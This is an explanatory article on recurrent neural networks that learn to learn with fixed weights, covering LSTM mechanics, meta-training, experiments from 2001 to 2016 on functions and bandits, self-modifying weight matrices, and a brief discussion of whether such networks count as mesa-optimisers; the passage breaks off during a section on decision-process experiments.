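# Recurrent networks that learn to learn: LSTMs, inner learning algorithms and mesa-optimisation

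## Learning with fixed weights: what the claim means

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training a system on many related tasks so that it learns new ones faster. One form uses recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a memory forward. After enough training across tasks, such a network can keep improving at a new task through changes in its memory, while its trained parameters, or weights, stay fixed. In language models, the same effect is usually called in-context learning. In AI safety, it has contributed to an argument about mesa-optimisers, which are trained networks that themselves search for options that score well on an internal objective.

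The claim depends on the difference between a network's weights and its activations. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. When the network runs, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The resulting values are called activations. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input.

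Ordinary training changes a network's weights by gradient descent. The training program shows the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer (the loss), and works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the loss. It then moves each weight a little in the better direction and repeats the process, often millions of times. On this view, learning means changing the weights, so a network with frozen weights has stopped learning.

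The usual definition of learning does not require weights to change. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition from a textbook by Tom Mitchell, in which an algorithm learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. The paper gives the example of a biologist who has found a new insect species and wants to predict the length of the next specimen. Suppose that the average lengths of insect species cluster around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Before seeing any specimens, the biologist's best guess is 10 cm. If the first three specimens measure 16, 12 and 15 cm, Bayes' rule moves the guess to about 14.2, then 13.3, then 13.8 cm.

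A device can produce those guesses by storing only two numbers, how many insects it has seen and their total length. A network that holds these numbers in its activations can therefore learn about a species without changing its weights. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe trained recurrent networks in general this way. In their account, the network's memory moves from one set of sufficient statistics to the next. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything in the data that is relevant to the prediction.

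### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence. At each step, it takes in the new item and its state, the activations carried over from the previous step. Training unrolls the steps into one long chain and passes the error backward through it, which is called backpropagation through time. In a simple recurrent network, the error signal often shrinks toward zero or grows very large over long sequences, because each step rescales it.

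The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, deals with this by giving the network a separate memory cell and gates that control access to it. In the notation of Huisman, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *Are LSTMs good few-shot learners?*, with a tilde marking the candidate value, one step runs as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f) \\
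i_t &= \sigma(W_i[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o) \\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_c) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

$x_t$ is the new input, and the square brackets join it end to end with the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Every $W$ and $b$ is a set of weights. Everything with a $t$ in its subscript, except the input $x_t$, is an activation.

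The forget gate $f_t$ sets what fraction of each old cell value survives. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new material, the candidate value $\tilde{c}_t$, enters the cell. The cell state $c_t$ is the memory, the sum of what survives and what enters. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state $h_t$, which goes to the output and, at the next step, back into all the gates.

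A cell holds its value while its forget gate is at one and its input gate is at zero. When those settings are reversed, the candidate overwrites the value. When both gates are near one, the cell adds the candidate to its existing value, so it can keep a running count or total, as the insect problem requires. The gates are themselves activations, computed at each step from the input and the previous hidden state, so the same frozen weights can treat the same input differently depending on what came before it.

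The first LSTMs had only input and output gates. The forget gate was added later so that a network could reset its own state, as Greff, Srivastava and colleagues note in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015). They compared eight variants over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate and the output activation function were the most critical parts. But the older design was enough for learning to learn. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (2001), Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell tried several recurrent architectures and found that only the LSTM fully succeeded. They attributed this to its memory loop, which passes a value on unchanged, and its input gate, which can learn when to keep new information out.

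### Meta-training and the frozen-weights test

Ordinary training and meta-training use the same network but different data. Younger and colleagues trained one LSTM on functions of the form $y = ax_1^2 + bx_2^2 + cx_1x_2 + dx_1 + ex_2 + f$, with every coefficient between −1 and 1. Each choice of the six coefficients is one task, and the possible choices, with their probabilities, make up the task distribution.

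In its standard form meta-training begins by drawing a task, here a set of six coefficients, without giving them to the network. The program resets the state to a fixed starting value, so that nothing carries over from the last task. It then feeds in the first input, $x_1$, with a blank where an answer would go, and the network predicts $y_1$. At the second step the network receives $x_2$ together with the true $y_1$, and predicts $y_2$. This goes on to the end of the sequence, each input arriving with the correct answer to the one before. The program scores every prediction, adds up the losses, sends the total back through time and adjusts the weights. Then it draws another task. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, write the quantity to be minimised as

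$$
J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\sum_{t} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t),\; y_t\big)\right]
$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $f_\theta$ for the network's prediction and $\ell$ for the loss on one prediction. A network can make this sum small only by predicting well early in each sequence, which means learning each task from few examples. The weights hold still while a sequence runs and change only between tasks.

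The one-step delay stops the network from copying the current answer straight from its input to its output. Classification needs a further precaution, because the weights could otherwise store which label belongs to which class. In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2016), Santoro and colleagues therefore reshuffled the classes and their labels between episodes when training a network to name handwritten characters. A character that had label 3 in one episode might have label 1 in the next, so the network had to store the pairing in memory each time.

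A common variant splits each task in two. The network first reads a support set of examples with their answers. It then makes predictions on a query set without answers, and only these predictions count towards the loss. Huisman and colleagues used this format because it worked best in their experiments. A k-shot problem has k support examples, or k per class in classification. Reinforcement learning has no correct answers to feed in, so in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave the network its previous action and the reward that followed.

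Learning therefore happens on two timescales. The outer loop slowly adjusts the weights across tasks. The inner loop is whatever the network does with its state within one task. A network that learns this way is called a recurrent meta-learner. Gradient-based meta-learners such as MAML also have two loops, but their inner loop takes gradient steps on the weights.

To test whether a network can learn with fixed weights, the experimenter freezes the weights, draws tasks, resets the state at the start of each and plots the error against the number of examples seen. The frozen weights cannot record anything about the current task, so any fall in error as the network sees more examples must come through the state. Wang and colleagues ran this test on two-armed bandits, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown chances of paying out. They trained an LSTM for 20,000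 episodes of 100 pulls each, set the learning rate to zero and evaluated it on 300 new episodes. The LSTM lost less to bad choices than two standard hand-designed bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is the Bayes-optimal method.

As a control, they also trained the network without the reward input, keeping all other inputs. Performance fell to chance, so the gains depended on the network receiving information about its own results.

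The slope of the error curve matters more here than its height. Kirsch and colleagues point out that a network that has memorised the training tasks can score well from the first example, with nothing left to learn at test time. A slope on the training tasks also means something different from a slope on tasks quite unlike them.

### What a falling error can mean

Younger and colleagues had the same difficulty on a small scale. They trained an LSTM to learn Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND and XOR. Its error jumped when a new function began, then fell again within about ten examples. But only sixteen such functions exist, and the training data contained a hundred draws from them, about six for each function, so the functions in the new test sequences had almost certainly appeared in training. The researchers also found that four of the memory cells held a binary code, and four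 binary digits are just enough to number sixteen functions. The network had apparently stored the functions and was using the examples to identify the current one.

Another of their LSTMs learned a family of smooth functions, each defined by three continuous parameters, and its memory cells held three continuous values. A finite list could not cover such a family, and the natural interpretation is that the network was estimating the parameters. This evidence comes from inspecting the cells of small networks, and nobody altered the values to see whether the predictions would change accordingly.

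Selection from a stored list and estimation of something new can both be written down exactly. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues did so for noisy linear functions, where a task is a vector $w$ and each answer is $w \cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the possible tasks are a list $w^{(1)}, \ldots, w^{(M)}$, all equally likely, the best estimate is a weighted average of the list:

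$$
\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)
$$

Each stored task loses weight exponentially as its squared errors mount up. If instead any vector is possible, with a standard normal distribution as the prior, the best estimate is ridge regression:

$$
\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y
$$

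where $X$ and $y$ collect the inputs and answers seen so far and $I$ is the identity matrix. Take the simplest case, a line through the origin with noise variance 0.25. A learner has stored the slopes −1 and 1, and the true slope is 2. After one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, selection gives a slope of almost exactly 1 and ridge regression gives 1.6. After ten such examples selection still gives 1, and ridge regression has reached 1.95. The two can look alike on the training tasks, and a task from off the list separates them.

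Raventós and colleagues applied this comparison to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers look back over the whole sequence instead of carrying a state. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like selectors, and those trained on more tasks moved closer to ridge regression. A sharp change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Past that point, more training data per task made the networks better at new tasks instead of the stored ones. Selection would still have given a lower training loss there, so the training objective alone does not determine which procedure a network learns.

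The two procedures can also use different mechanisms within the network. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes and cut internal connections one at a time to see which mattered. With few processes, the network identified which one had produced the sequence and retrieved its stored probabilities. With many, it predicted the next symbol from how often each symbol had followed earlier appearances of the current one. With an intermediate number, it estimated from these frequencies at first, then gradually shifted to selecting a stored process as training continued.

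For language models, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar split between groups of attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier in the text. Removing one group destroyed recognition of the task, while removing the other mainly lowered accuracy. "Recognition" here largely means identifying which labels the task uses, which is looser than finding a task on a list. All of this evidence comes from transformers and may not hold for LSTMs.

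The error could also fall because the network is searching, meaning that it generates or considers options, scores them by an objective represented inside it and acts on the best. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for systems that do this. Under that definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, which behaviour alone does not establish. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably without optimising anything, because the person who designed it did the searching.

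The insect problem shows why the frozen-weights test cannot detect search. One network might compute the estimate from its count and total by a fixed formula, while another might try out many candidate lengths internally, score each against the specimens and the prior, and keep the best. Both would predict 13.8 cm after the third specimen, and their error curves would be identical. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the general point about recurrent networks that play bandit games, in the discussion under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a forum post on work by Wang and colleagues. The best policy in a bandit game has to depend on past rewards, so a well-trained network will adapt to them, and Shah considers this adaptation roughly zero evidence that the weights encode a search algorithm.

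It is unclear exactly what counts as search. Selecting from a list involves options and scores, as search does, while ridge regression solves a minimisation problem exactly without trying alternatives. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, another forum post, concludes that for most networks it is very hard to say whether their computation counts as optimisation, planning or search with an objective. The dispute over mesa-optimisation depends on the answer. A recurrent network can pass the frozen-weights test by selection or estimation alone, so finding out whether it searches requires examining its internal computation.

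## 1990 to 2001: building, then training, networks that learn with fixed weights

The idea of a network that learns with fixed weights began with Cotter and Conwell (1990), who proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that change weights. Their theorem applies to most of the networks and learning algorithms in use at the time. To demonstrate it, they combined a network that learned by backpropagation and its learning procedure into a single fixed-weight system.

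A learning rule computes new weights from the old weights and the latest data, and the rule itself stays the same. The weights are therefore variables that change over time under a fixed law. Cotter and Conwell (1991), in *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, described this as an equivalence between learning algorithms and systems of differential equations with fixed coefficients. They concluded that understanding a physiological network may require finding the values of fixed parameters spread throughout it.

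### Replacing a weight with a signal loop

Younger and colleagues draw the conversion for a single connection in four steps, ignoring some details of timing:

1. Start with an ordinary connection and a learning rule. The rule computes the new weight from the input, the output, the error and the old weight.
2. Replace the rule with a recurrent network that computes the same function. A large enough network can approximate the rule, and it has to be recurrent because the old weight must now survive from step to step as a signal travelling around a loop.
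3. Replace the connection with a unit that multiplies the input by the signal in the loop. No weight has to change any more.
4. If the design allows only ordinary units, which add up their inputs, replace the multiplying unit with a small network of ordinary units that does the same job.

Take the task $y = wx$, where the true $w$ is 2 and the learner's estimate $\hat{w}$ starts at 0. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.2, gives the rule

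$$
\hat{w}_{\text{new}} = \hat{w} + 0.2\,(y - \hat{w}x)\,x
$$

The first example is $x = 1$, $y = 2$. The learner predicts 0, which is too low by 2, and adds 0.2 × 2 × 1 to its estimate, raising it to 0.4. For $x = 2$, $y = 4$, it predicts 0.8, which is too low by 3.2, and adds 0.2 × 3.2 × 2, raising the estimate to 1.68. When the first example is repeated, the error is 0.32 and the estimate rises to 1.744. All of this can happen with fixed weights, because the estimate circulates in the loop as an activation and the step size is a constant weight on the connection that feeds corrections into the loop.

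That constant suits only some inputs. Each example multiplies the error in the estimate by $1 - 0.2x^2$, which is 0.8 for $x = 1$ and 0.2 for $x = 2$. For $x = 4$ it is −2.2, so the estimate would overshoot 2 and end up further from it than before. Someone who builds the network by hand has to choose a safe value, whereas meta-training can fit the value to the task distribution.

An LSTM has parts that could run this rule. The cell state can hold $\hat{w}$, with the forget gate at one to keep the old value, and the input gate times the candidate can supply the correction. The prediction $\hat{w}x$ and the error times the input are both products of two activations. An ordinary unit only multiplies activations by fixed weights, but an LSTM's gates can multiply two activations together. For the prediction, the output gate can carry the current input and multiply the value read from the cell.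 For the correction, the candidate can carry the previous error, which is the answer that has just arrived minus the prediction from one step earlier. The input gate can carry the previous input, provided the network has kept it in the hidden state.

The match is only approximate. A gate takes values between 0 and 1, so negative inputs would need extra cells whose outputs cancel an offset. The tanh between the cell and the output also distorts large values. Storing the estimate at a tenth of its size would nearly remove this distortion, since tanh(0.2) is 0.197.

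In *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2021), Kirsch and Schmidhuber replaced every weight of an ordinary network with a tiny LSTM, and all the LSTMs shared one set of weights. They trained each LSTM to hold a weight and a bias in its state, multiply the weight by a function of the incoming signal, and update both numbers as backpropagation would. The LSTM's gates made the multiplication possible. After training on handwritten digits, the system could also learn to classify pictures of clothing using only forward passes, with 76% to 80% accuracy, though ordinary gradient descent did better. The experiment shows that LSTMs can carry out gradient descent in their states when trained specifically to do so. An LSTM trained only to predict well might learn a different procedure.

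In *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) designed four fixed-weight learners by hand, using units that multiply their inputs. Two had standard backpropagation embedded in their weights. The other two used a more efficient rule, also based on gradient descent, which the researchers found by trying variations in the wiring. All four learned both Boolean and continuous functions.

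Small changes to most of the weights did little harm to these networks, but the loop connections that stored information had to be accurate to within 0.5% because errors in a loop compound. With a loop weight of 0.99 instead of 1, a stored value of 2 would shrink to about 0.73 over 100 steps without corrections.

### Training in place of design

A designer who builds a learning rule into a network must already know the rule. Other researchers had used evolutionary search to find new rules, but the computation could become intractable for large networks. In 2001, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell proposed using gradient descent instead. They reasoned that every recurrent network is already a learner of some kind, because even with random weights it turns a history of examples into a next prediction. They called such a network "simply a very inefficient learning machine". Its error varies continuously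 with its weights, so gradient descent on the weights improves the learning procedure they encode.

In the scalar example, a network with a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.2 would reach an estimate of only 0.12 after the same three pairs. Its predictions over many such sequences would be poor, and a slightly larger step size would improve them. The outer loop can measure that improvement and raise the weight.

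This approach needs no new training algorithm, only meta-training data from many functions. The researchers first considered giving the network its previous error as feedback, but chose the previous correct answer instead. Training isn't guaranteed to produce a good learner, because gradient descent can stall at a bad one.

Fixed-weight learners trained in this general way already existed. In *Fixed-Weight Controller for Multiple Systems* (1997), Feldkamp and Puskorius of Ford's research laboratory trained one recurrent network to stabilise three unrelated simulated systems without telling it which one it was controlling. Without control, one system settled to fixed values, another moved quasi-periodically, and the third was chaotic. The network had two recurrent layers, with eight and six ordinary units. In the harder version of the task, each system needed a different steady control signal,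 so the network had to identify the system from its inputs and its own state.

The controller recovered quickly when the researchers switched systems mid-run. They also restarted each system a million times from random states. Without noise, no variable was more than 0.13 from its target of zero after 100 steps. With noise, the controller rarely lost control, and only briefly.

The same group had earlier trained a network to predict 13 different time series. It adjusted after each switch from one series to another, and it also predicted new series well when their parameters differed modestly from the originals. Feldkamp and Puskorius expected their controller to work only on the systems it had been trained for and modest variations of them. This is closer to selecting from a stored list than to learning something new, and they declined to call the result "robust" or "adaptive". Prokhorov,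 Feldkamp and Tyukin (2002) later argued in *Adaptive behavior with fixed weights in RNN* that such behaviour is a natural consequence of prior training.

The work of 2001 therefore added a general claim about recurrent networks, and tests on families with infinitely many functions.

### The experiments of 2001

Younger and colleagues used three families of functions, each with two inputs. One was the set of sixteen Boolean functions. The semi-linear family was

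$$
y = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3)\big)
$$

with inputs and parameters between −1 and 1. These are the functions that a single unit with two inputs and a bias can compute with weights in that range. The last was the six-coefficient quadratic family, whose outputs the researchers rescaled to lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

An LSTM with one hidden layer of six memory cells and six ordinary units was enough for the Boolean and semi-linear families. The quadratics needed twelve memory cells and six ordinary units, followed by a second hidden layer of 40 ordinary units. The table gives the results on separately generated test data. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

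| Family | Examples per function | Epochs of meta-training | Mean squared error | Steps to learn a new function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 256 | 800 | 0.0058 | 10 |
| Semi-linear, short sequences | 64 | 10,000 | 0.0008 | 10 |
| Semi-linear, long sequences | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.0025 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 100 | 25,000 | 0.00068 | 35 |

The outer loop was slow. Meta-training on Boolean functions used about 20 million examples, at 25,600 per epoch, to produce a network that learned a function within ten examples.

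Ten steps is close to the minimum for that family. A Boolean function of two inputs has four input combinations, and randomly drawn examples take 8.3 steps on average to cover them all. If all sixteen functions are equally likely, the outputs for some combinations give no information about the others, so no learner can be sure of the whole function until it has seen all four.

The LSTMs learned workable procedures for the continuous families, but these had more room for improvement. The examples had no noise, so a solver that knows the form of the function can generally determine a semi-linear function exactly from three examples and a quadratic from six. The LSTMs took 10 or 50 steps for the semi-linear functions and 35 for the quadratics (the paper's abstract gives 30).

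In the two semi-linear runs, the network learned in 10 steps with 64 examples per function and in 50 with 1,000. A slow start adds little to the average error over 1,000 examples, so training puts less pressure on the network to learn quickly. The run with 1,000 examples also had half as many epochs, and the published figures do not show how much each difference contributed to the slower learning.

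The networks kept receiving the correct answers, or targets, throughout testing. *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, which lists studies of this kind from 1996 onwards, observes that these studies assume a target is present during testing to prevent unlearning. This limits the method to settings where targets remain available.

A companion paper by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), described the experiments in more detail. Wang and colleagues later built on its method in their work on learning from rewards. They stressed that the learned procedure fits the structure of the family of tasks used in training, which lets the network learn new tasks from that family efficiently.

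### Inside the memory cells

To find out how the trained networks learned, Younger and colleagues looked at the outputs of the memory cells. They found a four-cell binary code for the Boolean functions, three continuous values for the semi-linear functions, and continuous values in the network that learned quadratic functions. The quadratic network also produced a signal roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps since the sequence began. They believed the network used this signal to give early errors more influence, which would speed up learning.

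Standard estimation methods use a signal of this kind. A running average, for example, moves $1/t$ of the way towards the $t$-th measurement, so the second measurement moves it halfway and the tenth moves it a tenth of the way. In the scalar example, such a signal would replace the fixed step size of 0.2 with one that starts large and shrinks. But the researchers only observed the signal and conjectured its role. It might only have marked the position in the sequence.

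The size of the memory is weak evidence that the network learned an approximate rule, which would also fit the 35 steps. A least-squares learner that kept an exact summary of the quadratic data would need 21 running totals, 15 for the inputs and 6 for their products with the answers. A rule that corrects the coefficients step by step, as in the scalar example, needs to store only the six current estimates. The twelve memory cells hold one number each, which is enough for the estimates but not for the full summary. The evidence is weak because the ordinary units in the same layer could also carry signals between steps.

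### Why only the LSTM fully succeeded

Younger and colleagues credited the LSTM's success to its memory loop and its input gate. To store information for a long time, a loop needs a linear unit and a weight of 1.0, or very nearly. In a simple recurrent network with a tanh in the loop, a stored value of 0.5 falls to about 0.30 after ten passes, even if the weight is exactly 1. An ordinary network must find a workable loop by training, and the hand-built networks of 1999 had shown how little error such a loop tolerates. The LSTM has the right loop from the start, and its input gate keeps irrelevant input from changing the stored value.

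Both reasons are plausible, but the comparison does not isolate them, because each architecture was trained with its own version of backpropagation. The Ford controller had no LSTM cells, yet it handled three systems with fixed weights after training with a method based on the Kalman filter, a standard tool for estimating changing quantities. The other networks may therefore have failed in 2001 because they were hard to train with the methods used, which leaves open what they could compute.

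### Networks that rewrite their own weights

Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a more radical design eight years earlier. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, described a recurrent network that changes its own weights while it runs. Every connection has a binary address. A group of output units, written $\text{mod}(t)$, spells out an address, and one further unit, $\Delta(t)$, gives the amount to add to the weight at that address:

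$$
w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\; g\big(\lVert \text{adr}(w_{ij}) - \text{mod}(t) \rVert^2\big)
$$

The function $g$ is close to 1 when the addresses match and close to 0 otherwise. The network can read any weight through a similar group of units, and it receives its errors through special inputs. Ten address units are enough for 1,000 connections. The connections that produce the addresses also have addresses, so in principle the network can change the way it changes itself, and so on without limit.

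Some parts stay fixed even here. Gradient descent adjusts the initial weights to reduce the total error over a sequence, and the network cannot change that criterion. After each sequence, the training program discards the modified weights and starts again from the adjusted initial ones. The modified weights thus store what the network has learned about the current sequence, as the state does in an LSTM. But an LSTM's learning procedure is in weights that stay fixed during a task, while Schmidhuber's network can overwrite its procedure partway through. Younger and colleagues noted the similarity to their own method and pointed out that their networks needed no special units for reading and changing weights.

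In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, Schmidhuber called the 1993 design a thought experiment meant to show that such algorithms are possible. The computation per step grows roughly with the square of the number of connections, and he expected the error surface to have many local minima, where gradient descent gets stuck. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the idea back to Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal to evolve learning procedures along with solutions, and forward to networks of 2025.

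Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, knew of few if any practical studies before their own. In their version, a weight matrix $W$ turns each input into an output, a key $k$, a query $q$ and a step size $\beta$. It then changes itself:

$$
W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar{v}_t) \otimes \phi(k_t)
$$

Here $\bar{v}_t$ is what the matrix currently returns for the key, $v_t$ is what it returns for the query and serves as the new target for the key, $\phi$ rescales the key, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other. As in the scalar example, the update is a step size times an error times an input, but here the matrix generates all three. Gradient descent trains only the initial matrix $W_0$.

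Irie and colleagues tested the self-modifying network on photographs from five classes. It reached 47.0% accuracy with one example per class and 61.4% with five. MAML, which trains starting weights for later gradient steps, had scored 48.7% and 63.1%. A network whose update procedure came from separate, fixed weights did as well as the self-modifying one, at 47.0% and 62.7%, so rewriting the procedure brought no gain on this test. It helped somewhat when the task changed partway through a sequence. After a switch from handwritten characters to photographs, the self-modifying network classified 53.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 50.4% for the network with the fixed procedure. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) applies the same kind of matrix to learning tasks in succession, again training only the initial weights.

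Stability is a recurring difficulty. *VisionHOPE* (2026) builds self-modifying networks for images. Its unconstrained self-updates were unstable, and it remedied this by controlling the step size. The overshoot at $x = 4$ in the scalar example is the simplest case of an update that is too large for its input.

Yom (2026), in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, argues that experiments have not achieved the original goal of a network that keeps rewriting its own learning algorithm as it learns. Irie and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since they concern useful changes within short sequences. Yom blames the training method, because gradients explode or vanish over a long run, so they can't be used to tell whether an early self-modification helped much later. Yom proposes instead to run many randomly varying copies of a network for a while and keep those that do best.

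## 2016 to 2018: recurrent agents that learn to do reinforcement learning

The LSTMs of 2001 received the correct answer after every prediction. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives only a reward, a number that measures how well things went, so it has to find the best action by trying. Trying unfamiliar actions (exploration) takes time away from using the best action known so far (exploitation), and a good learner has to balance the two. In 2016, two groups showed almost simultaneously that a recurrent network can learn such a learning procedure and run it in its state. Wang and colleagues did this at DeepMind, and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) reported closely related experiments from Berkeley and OpenAI.

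Both groups used standard reinforcement learning for the outer loop. In the method that Wang and colleagues chose, the network has two outputs: a probability for each action, and an estimate $V$ of the reward still to come. In its simplest form, the training signal is

$$
\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t
$$

where $r_t$ is the reward just received and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A positive $\delta_t$, or reward prediction error, means that things went better than expected, and training then makes the action more likely in similar circumstances. A negative one makes it less likely. The method is model-free, which means that it strengthens actions that worked without learning how the environment responds to them. A model-based method also learns how the environment responds, and compares actions by looking ahead.

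### The shared design

As in standard meta-training, the network's state lasts for one task and its weights change only between tasks. Instead of the previous correct answer, the network receives its previous action and the reward that followed.

Duan and colleagues let the agent make several attempts at each task, for example two runs through the same maze. A further input marks the end of an attempt, but the network's hidden state carries over to the next one, so the agent can start its second run with a memory of the first. Training maximises the total reward across all the attempts. This encourages exploration, because an action that lowers the reward early on can still raise the total if the information it provides helps the agent earn more reward later.

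Wang and colleagues used LSTMs, with 48 cells in most experiments. Duan and colleagues used 256 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have no separate memory cell. One of a GRU's two gates sets how far each value in the state moves from its old value towards a new candidate, and the other sets how much of the old state goes into that candidate. The effect therefore does not depend on the specific structure of an LSTM.

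### Bandits and the algorithms designed for them

In a bandit game, the usual measure of failure is regret. If the best lever pays $\mu^*$ on average and the lever chosen at step $t$ pays $\mu_{a_t}$, the regret after $T$ pulls is

$$
R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})
$$

The three standard algorithms keep regret down in different ways. UCB adds a bonus to each lever's average reward so far, and the bonus is larger for levers that it has pulled less often. Duan and colleagues used the version

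$$
\text{score}_i = \hat{\mu}_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{T_i}}
$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the average reward from lever $i$, $T_i$ is the number of times the player has pulled it and $c$ is adjustable. Suppose that the left lever has paid on 6 of 10 pulls and the right on 1 of 2. With $c = 1$, the scores for the 13th pull are 1.32 and 2.10, so UCB tries the right lever despite its lower average.

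Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each lever's payout rate, draws one value from each distribution and pulls the lever with the highest draw. The Gittins index assigns each lever a number that includes the value of what the player might learn by pulling it. Pulling the lever with the highest index is optimal when the levers are independent, the game is endless and rewards are discounted.

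Wang and colleagues' LSTM had done better than the first two methods and worse than the third on bandits with two independent levers. Duan and colleagues varied the number of levers and the length of the game. The table gives some of their results, as total reward averaged over 1,000 new bandits.

| Pulls | Levers | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | Trained GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
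| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The GRU's small leads over the Gittins index do not mean that it beat Bayes-optimal play, because these games end after a fixed number of pulls and the researchers could compute the index only approximately. Work from 2018 to 2021 examined more directly how close such networks come to Bayes-optimal behaviour.

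With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the GRU performed much worse than the Gittins index. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate games played with the index, and it then performed as well as the index. So the network could implement a better learning procedure than the one it had learned from reward. The 2001 comparison of architectures left open whether the networks or their training caused the failures, but this test suggests that the training was the cause here.

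### Using the structure of the tasks

When the levers are independent, a trained network can exploit little beyond the range of payout rates. Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks with hidden regularities. In one set, the two payout rates always added up to 1, so every pull of one lever also gave information about the other. Agents trained on these linked levers performed about as well as the Gittins index. They did worse on independent levers than an agent trained on independent levers, because they relied on a regularity that was absent.

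Training on easy versions, with payout rates of 0.1 and 0.9, carried over to hard ones with rates of 0.4 and 0.6. But agents trained only on the hard version did relatively poorly on the others, perhaps because they had never learned the hard version properly.

In another experiment, the agent had to give up immediate reward to get information. Of eleven levers, nine gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5, and the position of the good lever changed from game to game. The eleventh always gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the good lever. For example, 0.2 meant lever 2. Each game lasted five pulls. A player who starts with the eleventh lever earns 0.55 on average and then 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for a total of 20.55, compared with an average of 11 for a player who ignores it and searches the others one by one.

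The trained LSTM pulled the informative eleventh lever once and then went straight to the good one. Thompson sampling only pulls levers that might be the best, and the eleventh never is, so it searched among the other ten even with the true prior.

In a further set of games the payout rates drifted, slowly in some and quickly in others. A common model of animal learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, moves an estimate towards each new reward:

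$$
V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(r - V)
$$

This is the same kind of correction as in the scalar example of the hand-built networks, with $\alpha$ as the step size. When payouts change quickly, $\alpha$ should be large, because old rewards soon become irrelevant. The LSTM had lower regret than a learner using the best fixed value, 0.5. When the researchers fitted the rule to the LSTM's choices, the fitted $\alpha$ was higher in the fast-changing games. They fitted the fixed learner's choices in the same way and recovered its constant value, so the fitting had not produced the difference. The LSTM was probably not running exactly this rule, because the fit improved when the model included occasional unexplained choices.

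### Decision processes, mazes and unfamiliar pictures

Duan and colleagues also tested their agents on random decision processes, where an action affects what the agent faces next, unlike in a bandit game. Each process had ten situations and five actions. Each action gave a noisy reward, and the probabilities of the next situation depended on the current situation and the action. The agent made between 10 and 100 attempts of ten steps at each process.

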